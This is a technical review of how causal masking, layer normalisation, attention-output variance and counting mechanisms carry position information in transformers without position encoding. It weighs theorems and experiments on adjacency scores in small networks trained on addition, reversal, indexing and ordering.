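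They studied a network made only of attention layers, with no residual connections or layer normalisation. In such a network, multiplying together the tables of attention weights from all the layers gives each original token's share in the final hidden state at each position. Wu and colleagues prove that the first token's share approaches 1 at every position as the number of layers grows. For any other token j, the share is at most

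C(1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ

where t is the number of layers after the first, C is a constant below 1 and ε is a lower limit on the attention weights. The theorem assumes that the query and key matrices stay bounded, which ensures that such a limit exists, and that the product of the value matrices does too.

The proof bounds token j's share of any hidden state, layer by layer. The causal mask keeps token j out of the hidden states at the j − 1 positions before it. Every position from j onward gives each of these hidden states an attention weight of at least ε, leaving at most 1 − (j − 1)ε for hidden states that can contain token j. Token j's largest share therefore shrinks by at least this factor in every layer. The first token's share need not shrink, because no position comes before it.

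The effect appears with just three tokens and equal attention weights. After one layer, each token has a 1/3 share at position 3. After two layers, the first, second and third tokens have shares of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, and after three layers they have 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04.

Chowdhury shows that with equal weights in a long sequence, a token's influence on the last position after H layers is proportional to (ln 1/x)^(H−1), where x is the token's position as a fraction of the sequence length. Every token has the same influence with one layer, but with two, a token 1% of the way through the sequence has nearly seven times the influence of one in the middle. Residual connections add a separate peak at the last token, because its embedding can reach the output without being averaged with others.

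Chowdhury tested the theory on an untrained 24-layer language model, Qwen2-0.5B, by measuring how strongly a small change to each of 2,048 input tokens would affect the last position. The measurements had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the theory's predictions. The rank correlation was also 0.99 between versions of the model with and without rotary encoding, which has no effect on average when the queries and keys are random. The agreement between theory and measurement is good evidence that equal attention weights fairly describe real architectures before training.

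Residual connections can also prevent the first token from dominating completely. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) assigns each layer a number between 0 and 1 for the weight of attention relative to the residual connection. It proves that in an infinitely deep network, the first token dominates completely only if these numbers sum to infinity. If the sum is finite, every token keeps some influence at its own position.

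Wu and colleagues also trained a two-layer attention-only network to find, among eight labelled items, the one that matched a query. In the training data, the match was always either first or last. With a causal mask and no position encoding, the network learned to favour the first position but not the last. With sinusoidal or rotary encoding, it learned to favour both. Wu and colleagues conclude that the mask only favours early tokens and does not imitate a position encoding. This may not hold for complete transformers, which have components that this network lacked.

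### How layer normalisation produces a recency bias

One of those components is layer normalisation, and Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders*, argue that it resolves the conflict. They set the theorem of Wu and colleagues against the findings of Zuo and colleagues, which they describe as an attention bias toward recent tokens. (Zuo and colleagues in fact measured the similarity of hidden states, not attention.)

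Kim and colleagues analyse a network with no learned weights, which uses the normalised hidden states directly as queries, keys and values. They say that attention scores have a recency bias if, among earlier positions, nearer ones always score higher than more distant ones. They prove that the second layer's attention scores have this bias if the embeddings are random with no preferred direction and d is large.

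In the first layer, a token has a score of √d with itself and about 0 with every other token. It therefore gives itself E = e^√d times as much weight as it gives any other token, and its output is an average in which its own vector counts E times. The dot product of the outputs at position i and an earlier position j is d/(E + i − 1), which doesn't depend on j. Layer normalisation then rescales both outputs to the same length. Since the outputs get shorter from one position to the next, rescaling enlarges the later ones more. The second-layer score is

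Sᵢⱼ = √d (E + j − 1) / √((E² + i − 1)(E² + j − 1))

which rises with j. If tokens gave themselves no extra weight, E would be 1 and the formula would reduce to √d × √(j/i). In this network, the second-layer score is simply √d times the cosine similarity at layer 1, so the theorem is also a statement about the adjacency pattern.

Kim and colleagues prove that, without layer normalisation, the second-layer scores are the same for all earlier positions. In their simulation, scores in deeper layers increasingly concentrate on the first tokens, in line with Wu and colleagues' results. Cosine similarity divides by the vectors' lengths even when the network does not. The hidden states of a network without layer normalisation can therefore have an adjacency pattern that the dot products in its next layer will not reflect.

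Herasimchyk and colleagues point out that the two theorems concern different quantities. Wu and colleagues add up each token's influence over all layers, whereas Kim and colleagues rank the scores within a single layer. The three-token example shows that both kinds of bias can exist in the same hidden states. After two layers of equal averaging, position 3 compares with the earlier positions as follows:

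| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product with position 3 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Length of the hidden state | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Cosine with position 3 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

When the hidden states are scaled to equal length, the one at position 3 is closer to position 2 than to position 1, even though the first token makes up 61% of it and its dot product with position 1 is higher. This is because the hidden state at position 2 is also mostly the first token, with some of the second added, so it points in nearly the same direction as the one at position 3.

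### When the recency bias is large enough to matter

The theorem guarantees the order of the scores, but the differences between them can be too small to notice. Kim and colleagues simulated their network 100,000 times with ten vectors of 64 components each. They saw no clear recency bias when the embeddings had no preferred direction, even with layer normalisation. This is because E is e⁸, or about 2,981, so more than 99% of each token's attention goes to itself and there is hardly any averaging. For position 10, the formula gives a second-layer score of 0.00268 with position 1 and 0.00269 with position 9.

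The bias became clear when Kim and colleagues added a common vector to all the embeddings, so that any two had a cosine of 0.5. The first-layer score between different tokens is then 4 instead of 0. At position 10, the nine earlier tokens together receive 14% of the attention instead of 0.3%, enough for the averages to overlap. By the same derivation, the second-layer score at position 10 rises from 4.36 with position 1 to 4.64 with position 9. After softmax, position 9 gets about a third more attention than position 1. Kim and colleagues consider this case more realistic because trained language models usually have embeddings with a common direction.

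Without a common direction in the embeddings, the bias is weaker in the network of Kim and colleagues than in an ordinary untrained network. Tokens in their network attend so strongly to themselves only because each token's query and key are the same vector. In an ordinary untrained network, separate random matrices produce the queries and keys, so a token doesn't especially attend to itself. Attention then averages over tokens almost equally, and the similarities at layer 1 follow √(j/i) closely even without a common direction. Adding a common direction to an ordinary network reduces the differences between positions, but in the network of Kim and colleagues it makes them visible by weakening each token's attention to itself.

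Residual connections reduce the bias without removing it. Kim and colleagues prove that the order of the scores stays the same, and their simulation shows smaller differences between the scores. The residual connection adds each token's own vector to its hidden state a second time, so any two positions have a smaller proportion of their hidden states in common.

Kim and colleagues stress that this recency bias is not a relative position encoding. Like √(j/i), their score is the product of a factor that depends on i and a factor that depends on j, and it isn't a function of the distance between i and j. Their analysis leaves out feed-forward networks, multiple heads and learned weights.

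Omitting the query and key matrices matters most for untrained networks, because their random matrices keep the attention scores from following the similarities between hidden states. Dawes and colleagues measured the scores in the NoPE layers of larger models that also contain sliding-window layers. The scores depended only weakly on distance at the start of training, but a clear recency bias appeared early in training.

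## Vector size and counting as other carriers of position

The attention outputs of an untrained causal network get shorter at each later position, so their length alone could indicate position. Chi, Fan and colleagues proposed this explanation in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023), two years before Zuo and colleagues proposed theirs. Chi and colleagues measure a vector's size by the variance among its components, which equals the squared length divided by the number of components if the components average zero.

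### Why the attention output shrinks

The derivation covers the first attention block of an untrained NoPE network with vectors of d = 768 components, 12 heads and random matrices whose entries have a standard deviation of σ = 0.02. The inputs are distinct random vectors.

As in the earlier calculation, each component of a query, key or value has a variance of dσ², here 0.307, and the scores are small enough for position m to give each token it can attend to a weight of about 1/m. Averaging m independent values divides their variance by m. An output matrix then combines the heads and multiplies the variance by dσ² again. The attention output at position m therefore has a variance of

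d²σ⁴ / m = 0.094 / m

| Position | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 101 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.0944 | 0.0472 | 0.00944 | 0.000944 | 0.000934 | 0.000184 |
| Length of the output | 8.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 0.851 | 0.847 | 0.38 |

In the step about small scores, Chi and colleagues mistakenly give the variance of the scores as d²σ⁴/12, or 0.0079. A head's score is a sum of 64 products, each with a variance of (dσ²)², divided by √64, so its variance is 0.094. The proof counts 64 entries in each row of the query matrix, but each row has 768. Correcting this raises the standard deviation of the scores from 0.09 to 0.31, which makes the attention weights less even. The variance of the output is then about 10% higher at all but the earliest positions, though it still falls as 1/m.

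The formula becomes less accurate with larger starting weights. At σ = 0.2, the simulated variance deviated from the theory but still fell with position, while the adjacency score of Zuo and colleagues' networks dropped almost to chance. These results are compatible because averaging the simulation over 500 samples could reveal a trend too weak to order the positions within one sequence.

Even at σ = 0.02, a vector's length only roughly indicates a single token's position. For fixed random weights, the squared length at a given position varies by about 9% between random sequences, which corresponds to an error of about one position at position 10 and nine at position 100.

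Repeated tokens cause more trouble, and Chi and colleagues list as a limitation that their derivation does not include them. Suppose the value vectors of two tokens a and b have length 1 and are at right angles. With equal weights, the averages after each token of the sequence a, b, a have squared lengths of 1, 0.5 and 0.56, so the output vector gets longer when a is repeated. In a long string of random digits, the squared length levels off near 1/10 because there are only ten different vectors to average.

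Without a causal mask, the variance is the same at every position, and Chi and colleagues suggest that this is why BERT fails to train without position encodings.

### What layer normalisation leaves behind

Each later block receives the hidden states through layer normalisation, which removes differences in their size. The residual connection still preserves the position signal, because it adds the token's own embedding, with a variance of σ² = 0.0004, to the attention output, whose variance at position m is 0.094/m. Normalisation rescales this sum without changing the proportions of its two parts. The embedding contributes 0.4% of the variance at position 1, 4% at position 10, 30% at position 100 and 68% at position 512.

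A later block can detect this change because the attention output has more variance in some components than in others. For fixed weights, the variance of component j across input sequences, after normalisation, is

(mσ² + cⱼ) / (mσ² + d²σ⁴)

where cⱼ/m is the variance of that component of the attention output. On average, cⱼ equals d²σ⁴. For a component with cⱼ 10% above the average, the variance is 1.10 at position 1, 1.05 at position 236 and 1.03 at position 512. Such deviations are typically about 7%, so the signal in any one component is faint and a later block would have to combine many of them. Chi and colleagues did find that a probe could predict positions from an untrained network.

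Without the residual connection, the two mσ² terms would disappear, so the ratio would be the same at every position and normalisation would erase the signal.

### The variance in a pretrained language model

Chi and colleagues trained a 12-layer NoPE language model with 162 million parameters on web text to test whether the shrinkage survives training. They measured attention and variance on 500 samples of 512 tokens. At layer 1, the average attention remained nearly even and the variance fell with position much as the theory predicts. Higher layers departed from the theory on both measures.

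Chi and colleagues had expected the lowest layer to fit best because they thought training changes its weights least. They suggest that the higher layers rely more on meaning than on position, but they did not test this. The falling variance at layer 1 is better established than its proposed cause, even attention, because they averaged over all heads in a layer, and several heads that each concentrate on different tokens can have an even average.

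### Counting with a marked start token

When an attention head averages evenly over the tokens so far, a single token's share of the average can also reveal position, because it shrinks as the number of tokens grows. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that one head can use this share to count if the sequence opens with a distinctive token. In "rev(1234)=", the r can be that token because it occurs only once.

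The construction needs three components of the hidden state. The first is 1 for every token. The second is 1 for the r and 0 for every other token. The third starts at 0 and will hold the result.

The key matrix reads only the first component, so all keys are identical and position t gives each token a weight of exactly 1/t, whatever the query. The value matrix reads only the second component, so the value is 1 at the r and 0 elsewhere. The head's output is the average of a single 1 and t − 1 zeros, which is 1/t:

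| Token | r | e | v | ( | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | ) | = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Third component | 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.111 | 0.1 |

The feed-forward network then converts 1/t into t. Kazemnejad and colleagues rely here on a general theorem that a wide enough network can represent the required function, but it is easy to write one down. If x is the third component, this formula is correct for the first four positions:

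t = 1 + 2 ReLU(1 − x) + 4 ReLU(1/2 − x) + 6 ReLU(1/3 − x)

At the opening bracket, x is 0.25 and the terms 1, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 add up to 4. The fifth position needs an additional term, 8 ReLU(1/4 − x), and each later position needs another, so the whole prompt needs nine ReLU units.

This count has two advantages over vector size. Repeated digits do not affect it, because their values are all 0, and it occupies one fixed component that later layers can read directly.

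### From a count to a distance

The second theorem shows that, once the hidden states contain t, any later attention layer can compute a term that depends only on the distance between two tokens. This takes only two components of the query and key. If position t has the query (1, −t) and position i has the key (i, 1), their dot product is i − t. The 3 is at position 7, so its query is (1, −7). Its dot product is −1 with the key (6, 1) of the 2 at position 6, and −6 with the key (1, 1) of the r at position 1. The other components can add a term for the tokens' content.

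This particular term is a steady penalty on distance, like ALiBi, and it favours the current token itself over its neighbour. But Kazemnejad and colleagues note that the feed-forward network could write other functions of position, which would allow other relative encodings. For example, suppose it also writes t². A query of (2(t − 1), −1, −(t − 1)²) and a key of (i, i², 1) then have the dot product

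−(t − 1 − i)²

This score is 0 for the preceding token, −1 for the current token and the token two steps back, and lower for all others. If the head multiplies these scores by 4, about 96% of the attention from the 3 goes to the 2. A NoPE network can therefore, in principle, use a count to make a head attend to the preceding token.

The theorems show only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. Kazemnejad and colleagues write that the mechanism learned in practice "is not clear", and they looked for evidence separately by comparing the attention patterns of trained networks. The construction also leaves out layer normalisation, which they say a network can bypass.

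### How far a count can reach

The values 1/t and 1/(t + 1) get closer together as t grows. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes 1/t a weaker signal than a separate vector for each position. For example, a head at position t might need to score position t − 1 higher than position t − 2, using keys that contain 1/i for each position i. The two keys differ by 1/((t − 1)(t − 2)), which is 0.033 at position 7 and about 0.000001 at position 1,000. To make the scores differ by 4, the head would have to multiply this difference by 120 at position 7 and by about 4 million at position 1,000. A feed-forward network could convert 1/t to t first, but it would need more units as the maximum length grows.

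In their experiments, Huang and colleagues trained networks to copy strings of up to 50 tokens in which no token repeats. A network can solve this task with a head that attends to the preceding token. These are the shares of strings that the networks copied without error:

| Length of string | Learned position vectors | NoPE |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 51 to 100 | 1.000 | 0.770 |
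| 101 to 150 | 0.986 | 0.044 |

The NoPE networks failed on long strings even though Huang and colleagues tried many more configurations for them, with up to five layers instead of two. The position vectors had one advantage in this comparison, because each training string started at a random position and the network therefore learned vectors for positions far beyond 50. Kazemnejad and colleagues had found that NoPE generalised better than position vectors, but they used fixed sinusoidal vectors and trained only on the early positions.

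This result is consistent with the argument about 1/t but does not prove that the networks used 1/t. It also shows that NoPE networks can represent adjacency accurately at the lengths they were trained on, which were up to 50 tokens in this experiment. In a second experiment, they did so up to 128 tokens.

The severity of the limit depends on numerical precision. In bfloat16, the 16-bit number format that Chi and colleagues used for their language model, 1/1000 and 1/1001 round to the same number. Distinguishing 1/t from 1/(t + 1) takes roughly 2 log₂ t binary digits after the point, or about 20 at position 1,000. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) assumes a precision that grows with the logarithm of the length, so it can use 1/i in place of i without losing anything.

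By contrast, Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) prove in *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* that NoPE networks at fixed precision can recognise only star-free languages. This class excludes parity and all other modular counting, so no such network, however many layers or heads it has, can tell whether a string of arbitrary length has an even number of tokens. The running total of the attention weights can only grow, and eventually becomes so large that adding another token no longer changes it.

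The rounding rule affects whether a network can identify a token's neighbour. Nowak and colleagues first treat a token as absent if its weight is too small to change the running total. Under this rule, a network can record which symbols it has encountered, but it cannot keep updating a record of the latest one. With ordinary floating-point addition from left to right, a small weight can still change the sum of the values after the running total has stopped changing, which makes such a record possible in principle. These theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, so the limit does not apply to a 22-token reversal prompt.

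### Vector size after training on algorithmic tasks

Zuo and colleagues compared vector size with cosine similarity on their four tasks of addition, reversal, indexing and ordering. In the ordering task, the network has to work out how one string of digits rearranges another. For each prompt, they listed the lengths of the hidden states, repeated the list to fill a matrix and calculated the adjacency score. Taken literally, their definition gives higher scores to lengths that increase along the prompt. But they say the lengths mostly decrease in untrained networks and report high scores for them, so they must have counted decreasing lengths as being in order.

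Before training, the scores at layers 1 to 6 were between 0.90 and 0.99 on all four tasks. The lowest was for reversal at layer 1, where cosine similarity scored 0.97. Repeated digits may explain the difference, since they can make an average longer. After training, the length scores were much less regular:

| Task | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
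| Addition | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Reversal | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Indexing | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Ordering | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.43 |

Zuo and colleagues conclude that variance alone may not be enough for accurate position information. At layer 6, cosine similarity scored between 0.76 and 0.85, well above vector length on every task except indexing. But at layer 1, vector length scored higher on three of the four tasks, including indexing (0.93 against 0.80). On indexing, it also scored higher in every later layer except layer 2.

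The scores at layer 0 are a reason to be cautious about all of these comparisons. A NoPE network has no position information at that layer, yet the scores after training range from 0.22 to 0.74. Training has evidently given the characters embeddings of different lengths, so the fixed characters in the prompts can also affect the score, possibly in later layers too.

As with cosine similarity, the hidden states can carry position information even when the score is near 0.5. If the hidden states at four positions always had lengths of 3, 1, 4 and 2, the length would identify each position exactly, although only half of the pairs would be in decreasing order. The order can also return after a layer with a low score. On reversal, the score falls to 0.61 at layer 2 and returns to 0.93 at layer 3. Every attention layer averages again under the causal mask, so it can restore an order that the previous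 layer disturbed.

The comparison therefore limits the variance account to the early layers but does not refute it. Chi and colleagues derived the shrinkage only for the first attention block, and their language model departed from the theory in higher layers. The trained scores do rule out the idea that a steady decrease in vector length marks position throughout these networks.

Measurements of untrained networks cannot show which account is right, because in the idealised average, vector length and cosine similarity contain the same information. The cosine between the outputs at position i and an earlier position j is √(j/i), which equals the length at i divided by the length at j. The two measures differ after training. At layer 2 of the trained reversal network, length scores 0.61 and cosine similarity scores 0.98, so the directions of the hidden states remain ordered even though their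 lengths do not.

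## Layer profiles before and after training on four algorithmic tasks

To find out how training changes the adjacency pattern, Zuo and colleagues compared layer profiles before and after training on four tasks, using a separate NoPE network for each task.

### The tasks and the networks

| Task | Example prompt | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 123+456= | 975 |
| Reversal | rev(1234)= | 4321 |
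| Indexing | wherex(134504392,4)= | 2 |
| Ordering | order(67812,28716)= | 42130 |

In the addition task, the network outputs the sum (579) backwards so that it can carry as it goes. Indices start at zero, so in the indexing task the first 4 in 134504392 has index 2. In the ordering task, the network outputs the original index of each digit in a rearranged string. The rearranged string in the example starts with a 2, which has index 4 in 67812, so the output starts with a 4. The maximum prompt length is 9 tokens in the addition task and between 18 and 22 in the others, and about 90% of prompts have the maximum length.

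The standard configuration of six layers and 10.6 million parameters comes from *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), which used NanoGPT, a lightweight GPT implementation, with six attention heads per layer. That paper used absolute position encoding by default, but Zuo and colleagues left it out. They used 20,000 training and 20,000 test examples per task, with five random seeds. The trained networks got more than 90% of the test examples right, with one exception described below.

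### Training lowers the adjacency score

These are the average adjacency scores over 256 prompts, with the untrained network's score before each arrow and the trained network's score after it:

| Layer | Addition | Reversal | Indexing | Ordering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 → 0.48 | 0.49 → 0.58 | 0.49 → 0.55 | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.49 → 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.99 → 0.95 | 0.97 → 0.91 | 0.98 → 0.80 | 0.98 → 0.89 | 0.98 → 0.89 |
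| 2 | 1.00 → 0.98 | 0.99 → 0.98 | 0.99 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 0.98 | 0.995 → 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.00 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 0.995 → 0.98 |
| 4 | 1.00 → 0.98 | 0.99 → 0.88 | 0.99 → 0.88 | 1.00 → 0.77 | 0.995 → 0.88 |
| 5 | 1.00 → 0.88 | 0.99 → 0.82 | 0.99 → 0.79 | 1.00 → 0.80 | 0.995 → 0.82 |
| 6 | 1.00 → 0.85 | 0.99 → 0.83 | 0.99 → 0.83 | 1.00 → 0.76 | 0.995 → 0.82 |

Training lowers the adjacency score in 23 of 24 comparisons across layers 1 to 6 on the four tasks. The exception is layer 3 on reversal, where the trained and untrained networks both score 0.99. A high adjacency score is therefore not a sign of learning. At layer 6, a network with random weights that cannot reverse strings scores 0.99, while one that has learned to reverse 16-digit strings scores 0.83.

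The loss is large but far from complete. At layer 6, about 1 pair in 200 is out of order before training and nearly 1 in 5 afterwards, while a random ranking would put half the pairs out of order. The effect may be specific to this kind of network, since the recency bias in Dawes and colleagues' hybrid language models grows during training.

Zuo and colleagues describe the trained profile as highest at layer 2 and then gradually declining. This omits the drop at layer 1, where the average score falls by 0.09, compared with 0.02 at layers 2 and 3. On indexing, layer 1 scores lower than layer 6 (0.80 against 0.83), and the averaging at layer 2 then restores the order.

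The tasks differ mainly in where the later decline begins and how far the score falls. On addition, the score is still 0.98 at layer 4 and ends at 0.85. On ordering, it falls from 0.96 to 0.77 between layers 3 and 4 and ends at 0.76. Ordering may change the hidden states more, but the prompts also differ in ways that affect the score. For example, the single comparison in row 3 makes up a seventh of the score on a nine-token addition prompt and a sixteenth on an 18-token ordering prompt.

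The prompts also affect the scores at layer 0. After training, these scores are between 0.55 and 0.58 on reversal, indexing and ordering but 0.48 on addition, the only task whose prompts don't open with a fixed word. This fits the earlier point that digits can score above chance just because they resemble one another more than they resemble the opening characters.

### Deeper and wider networks

Zuo and colleagues also varied the number of layers, using the reversal task. Their averages cover the first three and last three layers of each trained network:

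| Layer | 6-layer network | 12-layer network | 24-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Third from last | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Second from last | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Last | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The last three layers of the 12-layer network score almost the same as those of the 6-layer network. The decline may therefore happen close to the output, however deep the network is. But it could also begin at layer 4 in both networks and then level off. Only the missing scores for layers 4 to 9 could distinguish these possibilities. The 24-layer network doesn't fit a simple decline, because it scores 0.84 at layer 3 and 0.90 at layer 22.

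Width, meaning the number of components in a hidden state, makes a bigger difference to the last layer. These are the scores for trained six-layer networks, again on reversal:

| Layer | Width 192 | Width 384 | Width 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
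| 6 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

The widest network's score hardly declines, and is 0.93 at layer 6. Like the standard network, it gets more than 90% of test examples right. A network can therefore solve reversal without losing much of the adjacency pattern in its late layers.

The narrowest network reached only 56% accuracy. Zuo and colleagues found that its wrong answers usually had only a few wrong digits. If errors on different digits were independent, getting 96.4% of digits right would be enough to get 56% of 16-digit strings completely right. The scores at layers 1 to 4 are between 0.92 and 0.96, so they don't reflect the low accuracy.

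The starting weights may explain why a wider network keeps more of the pattern. In the earlier calculation, g was the length of a value vector relative to the token's own embedding, and it is proportional to width. It starts at about 3.8, 7.7 and 15.4 for these three widths, so the running averages that create the pattern outweigh the embeddings by more in a wider network. Nobody has tested whether this difference persists through training. Three networks on one task are also weak evidence for a trend, although Zuo and colleagues write that width and depth had the same effects on the other tasks.

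### Variation between prompts

An average of 0.8 could mean that every prompt scores about 0.8, or that some prompts are well ordered and others are not. Zuo and colleagues therefore plotted the scores of all 256 prompts for indexing. In the untrained network, the scores after layer 0 cluster near 1. After training, only the scores at layers 2 and 3 cluster there, and those at the other layers are much more spread out.

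Large differences in score between prompts suggest that the particular digits affect how much a trained layer disrupts the order. If the layer rearranged the positions by a fixed rule, such as grouping the digits apart from the brackets, all prompts of the same length would get similar scores.

Zuo and colleagues do not give scores for the five seeds separately, so it is unclear how much of the difference between, say, 0.79 and 0.83 would remain after retraining.

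### Do the late layers discard the order?

Zuo and colleagues conclude that the network learns to keep the adjacency pattern in its early layers and gradually discards it in later ones. They consider this reasonable because a network with enough position information early on can use its later layers for other information the task requires.

"Learns to keep" goes beyond the evidence. The pattern is already present before training at every layer after the embeddings, so layers 2 and 3 might have it simply because training did not disrupt it. "Discards" is accurate only if a lower score means less order information, and the decline has at least two other possible explanations.

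One reason is that the final hidden states have to determine the network's predictions. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* used the standard next-token objective, which applies to the prompt as well as the answer. After most digits in a reversal prompt, the next token is another random digit, so the best prediction is the same at nearly all of these positions, whatever their order. At the equals sign, the hidden state has to determine the first digit of the answer, which doesn't require it to be more similar to the hidden states at nearby positions.

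The equals sign can explain only part of the decline. It is one of the 20 rows in a full-length reversal prompt, so a random ranking in that row would lower the score by only about 0.025. The actual drop at layer 6 is 0.16, so the order must also weaken among the digits. Predicting the next token does not require the order to weaken, since the 768-wide network has to make the same predictions and still scores 0.93.

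The other explanation is that the order survives but information about content drowns it out. Suppose each hidden state has an order part of length 1 and a content part of length 2, in separate components of the vector. The cosine between two order parts falls by 0.1 with each step of distance, and the content parts point in random directions. The cosine between two hidden states is then

(c_order + 4 c_content) / 5

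where c_order and c_content are the cosines of the two parts. One more step of distance lowers this by 0.02. With 384 components, chance similarities in content typically shift it by about 0.04, which is enough to put many pairs out of order. For a position with ten earlier ones, the expected row score is 0.84, close to what the trained networks score in their late layers. The order part alone would still score 1, and an attention head that read only those components would have access to all of it.

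Training can also make embeddings more similar for reasons unrelated to the tokens' positions in the input. Li and McClelland (2022), in *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks*, trained small transformers to sort items by shape, colour and texture. The embeddings of neighbouring shapes in the sorting order became more similar, and so did those of neighbouring colours, so a high cosine similarity partly reflected closeness in that order. In the digit tasks, similarities that depend on the digits' values could distort the adjacency score in the same way.

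The resemblance among digits can also make the late layers look more ordered than they are. On a full-length reversal prompt, this resemblance could raise the expected score to 0.67 even if all other similarities were random. If the baseline is 0.67 instead of 0.5, the standard reversal network's score of 0.83 at layer 6 is only about halfway between the baseline and a perfect score. Scoring only the digit positions would avoid this problem.

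These measurements do not show whether the network uses the order at a given layer. Showing that would take an ablation, which removes some information from a network and measures the effect on its output. Zuo and colleagues did not do one, but Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, did something similar with a 1.1-billion-parameter NoPE language model. They averaged the hidden states at each position and layer over 32,000 texts, so that differences in content cancelled out, and called the average the positional vector. They treated the rest of each hidden state as its content.

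They then removed one part or the other from the inputs to attention, for selected tokens. The measure is perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better:

| Tokens | Nothing removed | Positional vector removed | Content removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four | 7.56 | More than 1,000 | 8.20 |
| 4 to 256 | 7.56 | 13.36 | 10.55 |

The positional part of the first four tokens was essential to this model, while their content hardly mattered. However, language models often attend heavily to the first few tokens, so removing a large shared vector from them could do damage that has little to do with order. This makes the size of the effect harder to interpret than the milder result for later tokens.

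The same method would suit the reversal networks. Averaging the hidden states at each position over many random digit strings would remove most of the content, and the adjacency score of the averages would show whether the hidden states still encode the order. Subtracting the differences between these averages at layer 4, for example, and then measuring accuracy would show whether the later layers depend on them.

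### What happens between the start and the end

Zuo and colleagues measured their networks only before and after training, so their study doesn't show when the late layers lose their order. Checkpoints, copies of a network saved during training, would show this. If the late layers' scores fell long before accuracy rose, the finished solution could not have caused the drop. If the scores kept falling after accuracy levelled off, that further loss of order would be unnecessary for solving the task. Checkpoints would also show whether layers 2 and 3 stay ordered throughout training or lose their order and regain it.

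*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) later used the same 10.6-million-parameter configuration, with absolute position encoding, and tracked how it learned the individual digits of sums and products. These measurements show how performance changed during training, but not how the hidden states changed.

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, tracked hidden states. In their main task, the network received 16 numbers and had to output the first one, followed by the sum of each adjacent pair, modulo 17. Most of their experiments used a one-layer causal transformer with learned position vectors and attention without softmax. They measured the average cosine similarity between the hidden states at different output positions, excluding the first.

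The similarity was low at the start, rose quickly to about 0.95 and later fell. During the early phase, the network tended to output the same number repeatedly. Between steps 50 and 150, its loss (the error that training minimises) barely changed, but the share of attention on the correct inputs was already rising and the similarity was falling. The loss dropped suddenly only after that.

To test whether attention was responsible, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the correct inputs by 10 from the start of training. The similarity then peaked at about 0.6, and the network learned faster. Multiplying by 0.2 or 0.5 kept the hidden states nearly parallel for longer and delayed learning. So at least in this network, the similarity of the hidden states depends heavily on how well attention has learned the task.

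The similarity also rose and fell on addition and, to a lesser extent, on reversal. In networks with up to six layers trained on the main task, the similarity rose mildly in the early layers and came close to 1 toward the last layer. Language models went through a similar phase. In several sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, the average similarity in the last layer started between 0.4 and 0.65 and exceeded 0.9 within a few training steps. In OLMo-2 7B, it was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600.

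If Zuo and colleagues' networks behave the same way, their late layers did not move smoothly from the untrained profile to the trained one. The hidden states may first have become nearly parallel, then separated again as the network learned the task. The order could have weakened at either stage, and an average similarity cannot show which, because it doesn't depend on how the cosines are ordered. The comparison is also limited because Gopalani and Hu measured output positions, whereas the adjacency profiles cover the prompt.

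### What a network can do with random inner layers

The untrained profiles show that order is present from the start. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, tested whether a network can do anything useful with the structure that random weights provide. They froze all the attention and feed-forward layers at their random starting weights and trained only the token embeddings, the position vectors and the output matrix that turns the last hidden state into a prediction.

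They used four algorithmic tasks:

- Modular addition: add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 199.
- Retrieval: read up to 30 pairs, each a marker followed by its value, and output the value that belongs to a given marker.
- Decimal addition: add two ten-digit numbers, with all digits in reverse order.
- Parenthesis balancing: decide whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced.

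These are the median test accuracies over ten runs, for two-layer networks with a width of 1,024:

| Task | Fully trained | Random inner layers | Random inner layers and random position vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Retrieval | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 100% | 48.5% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |

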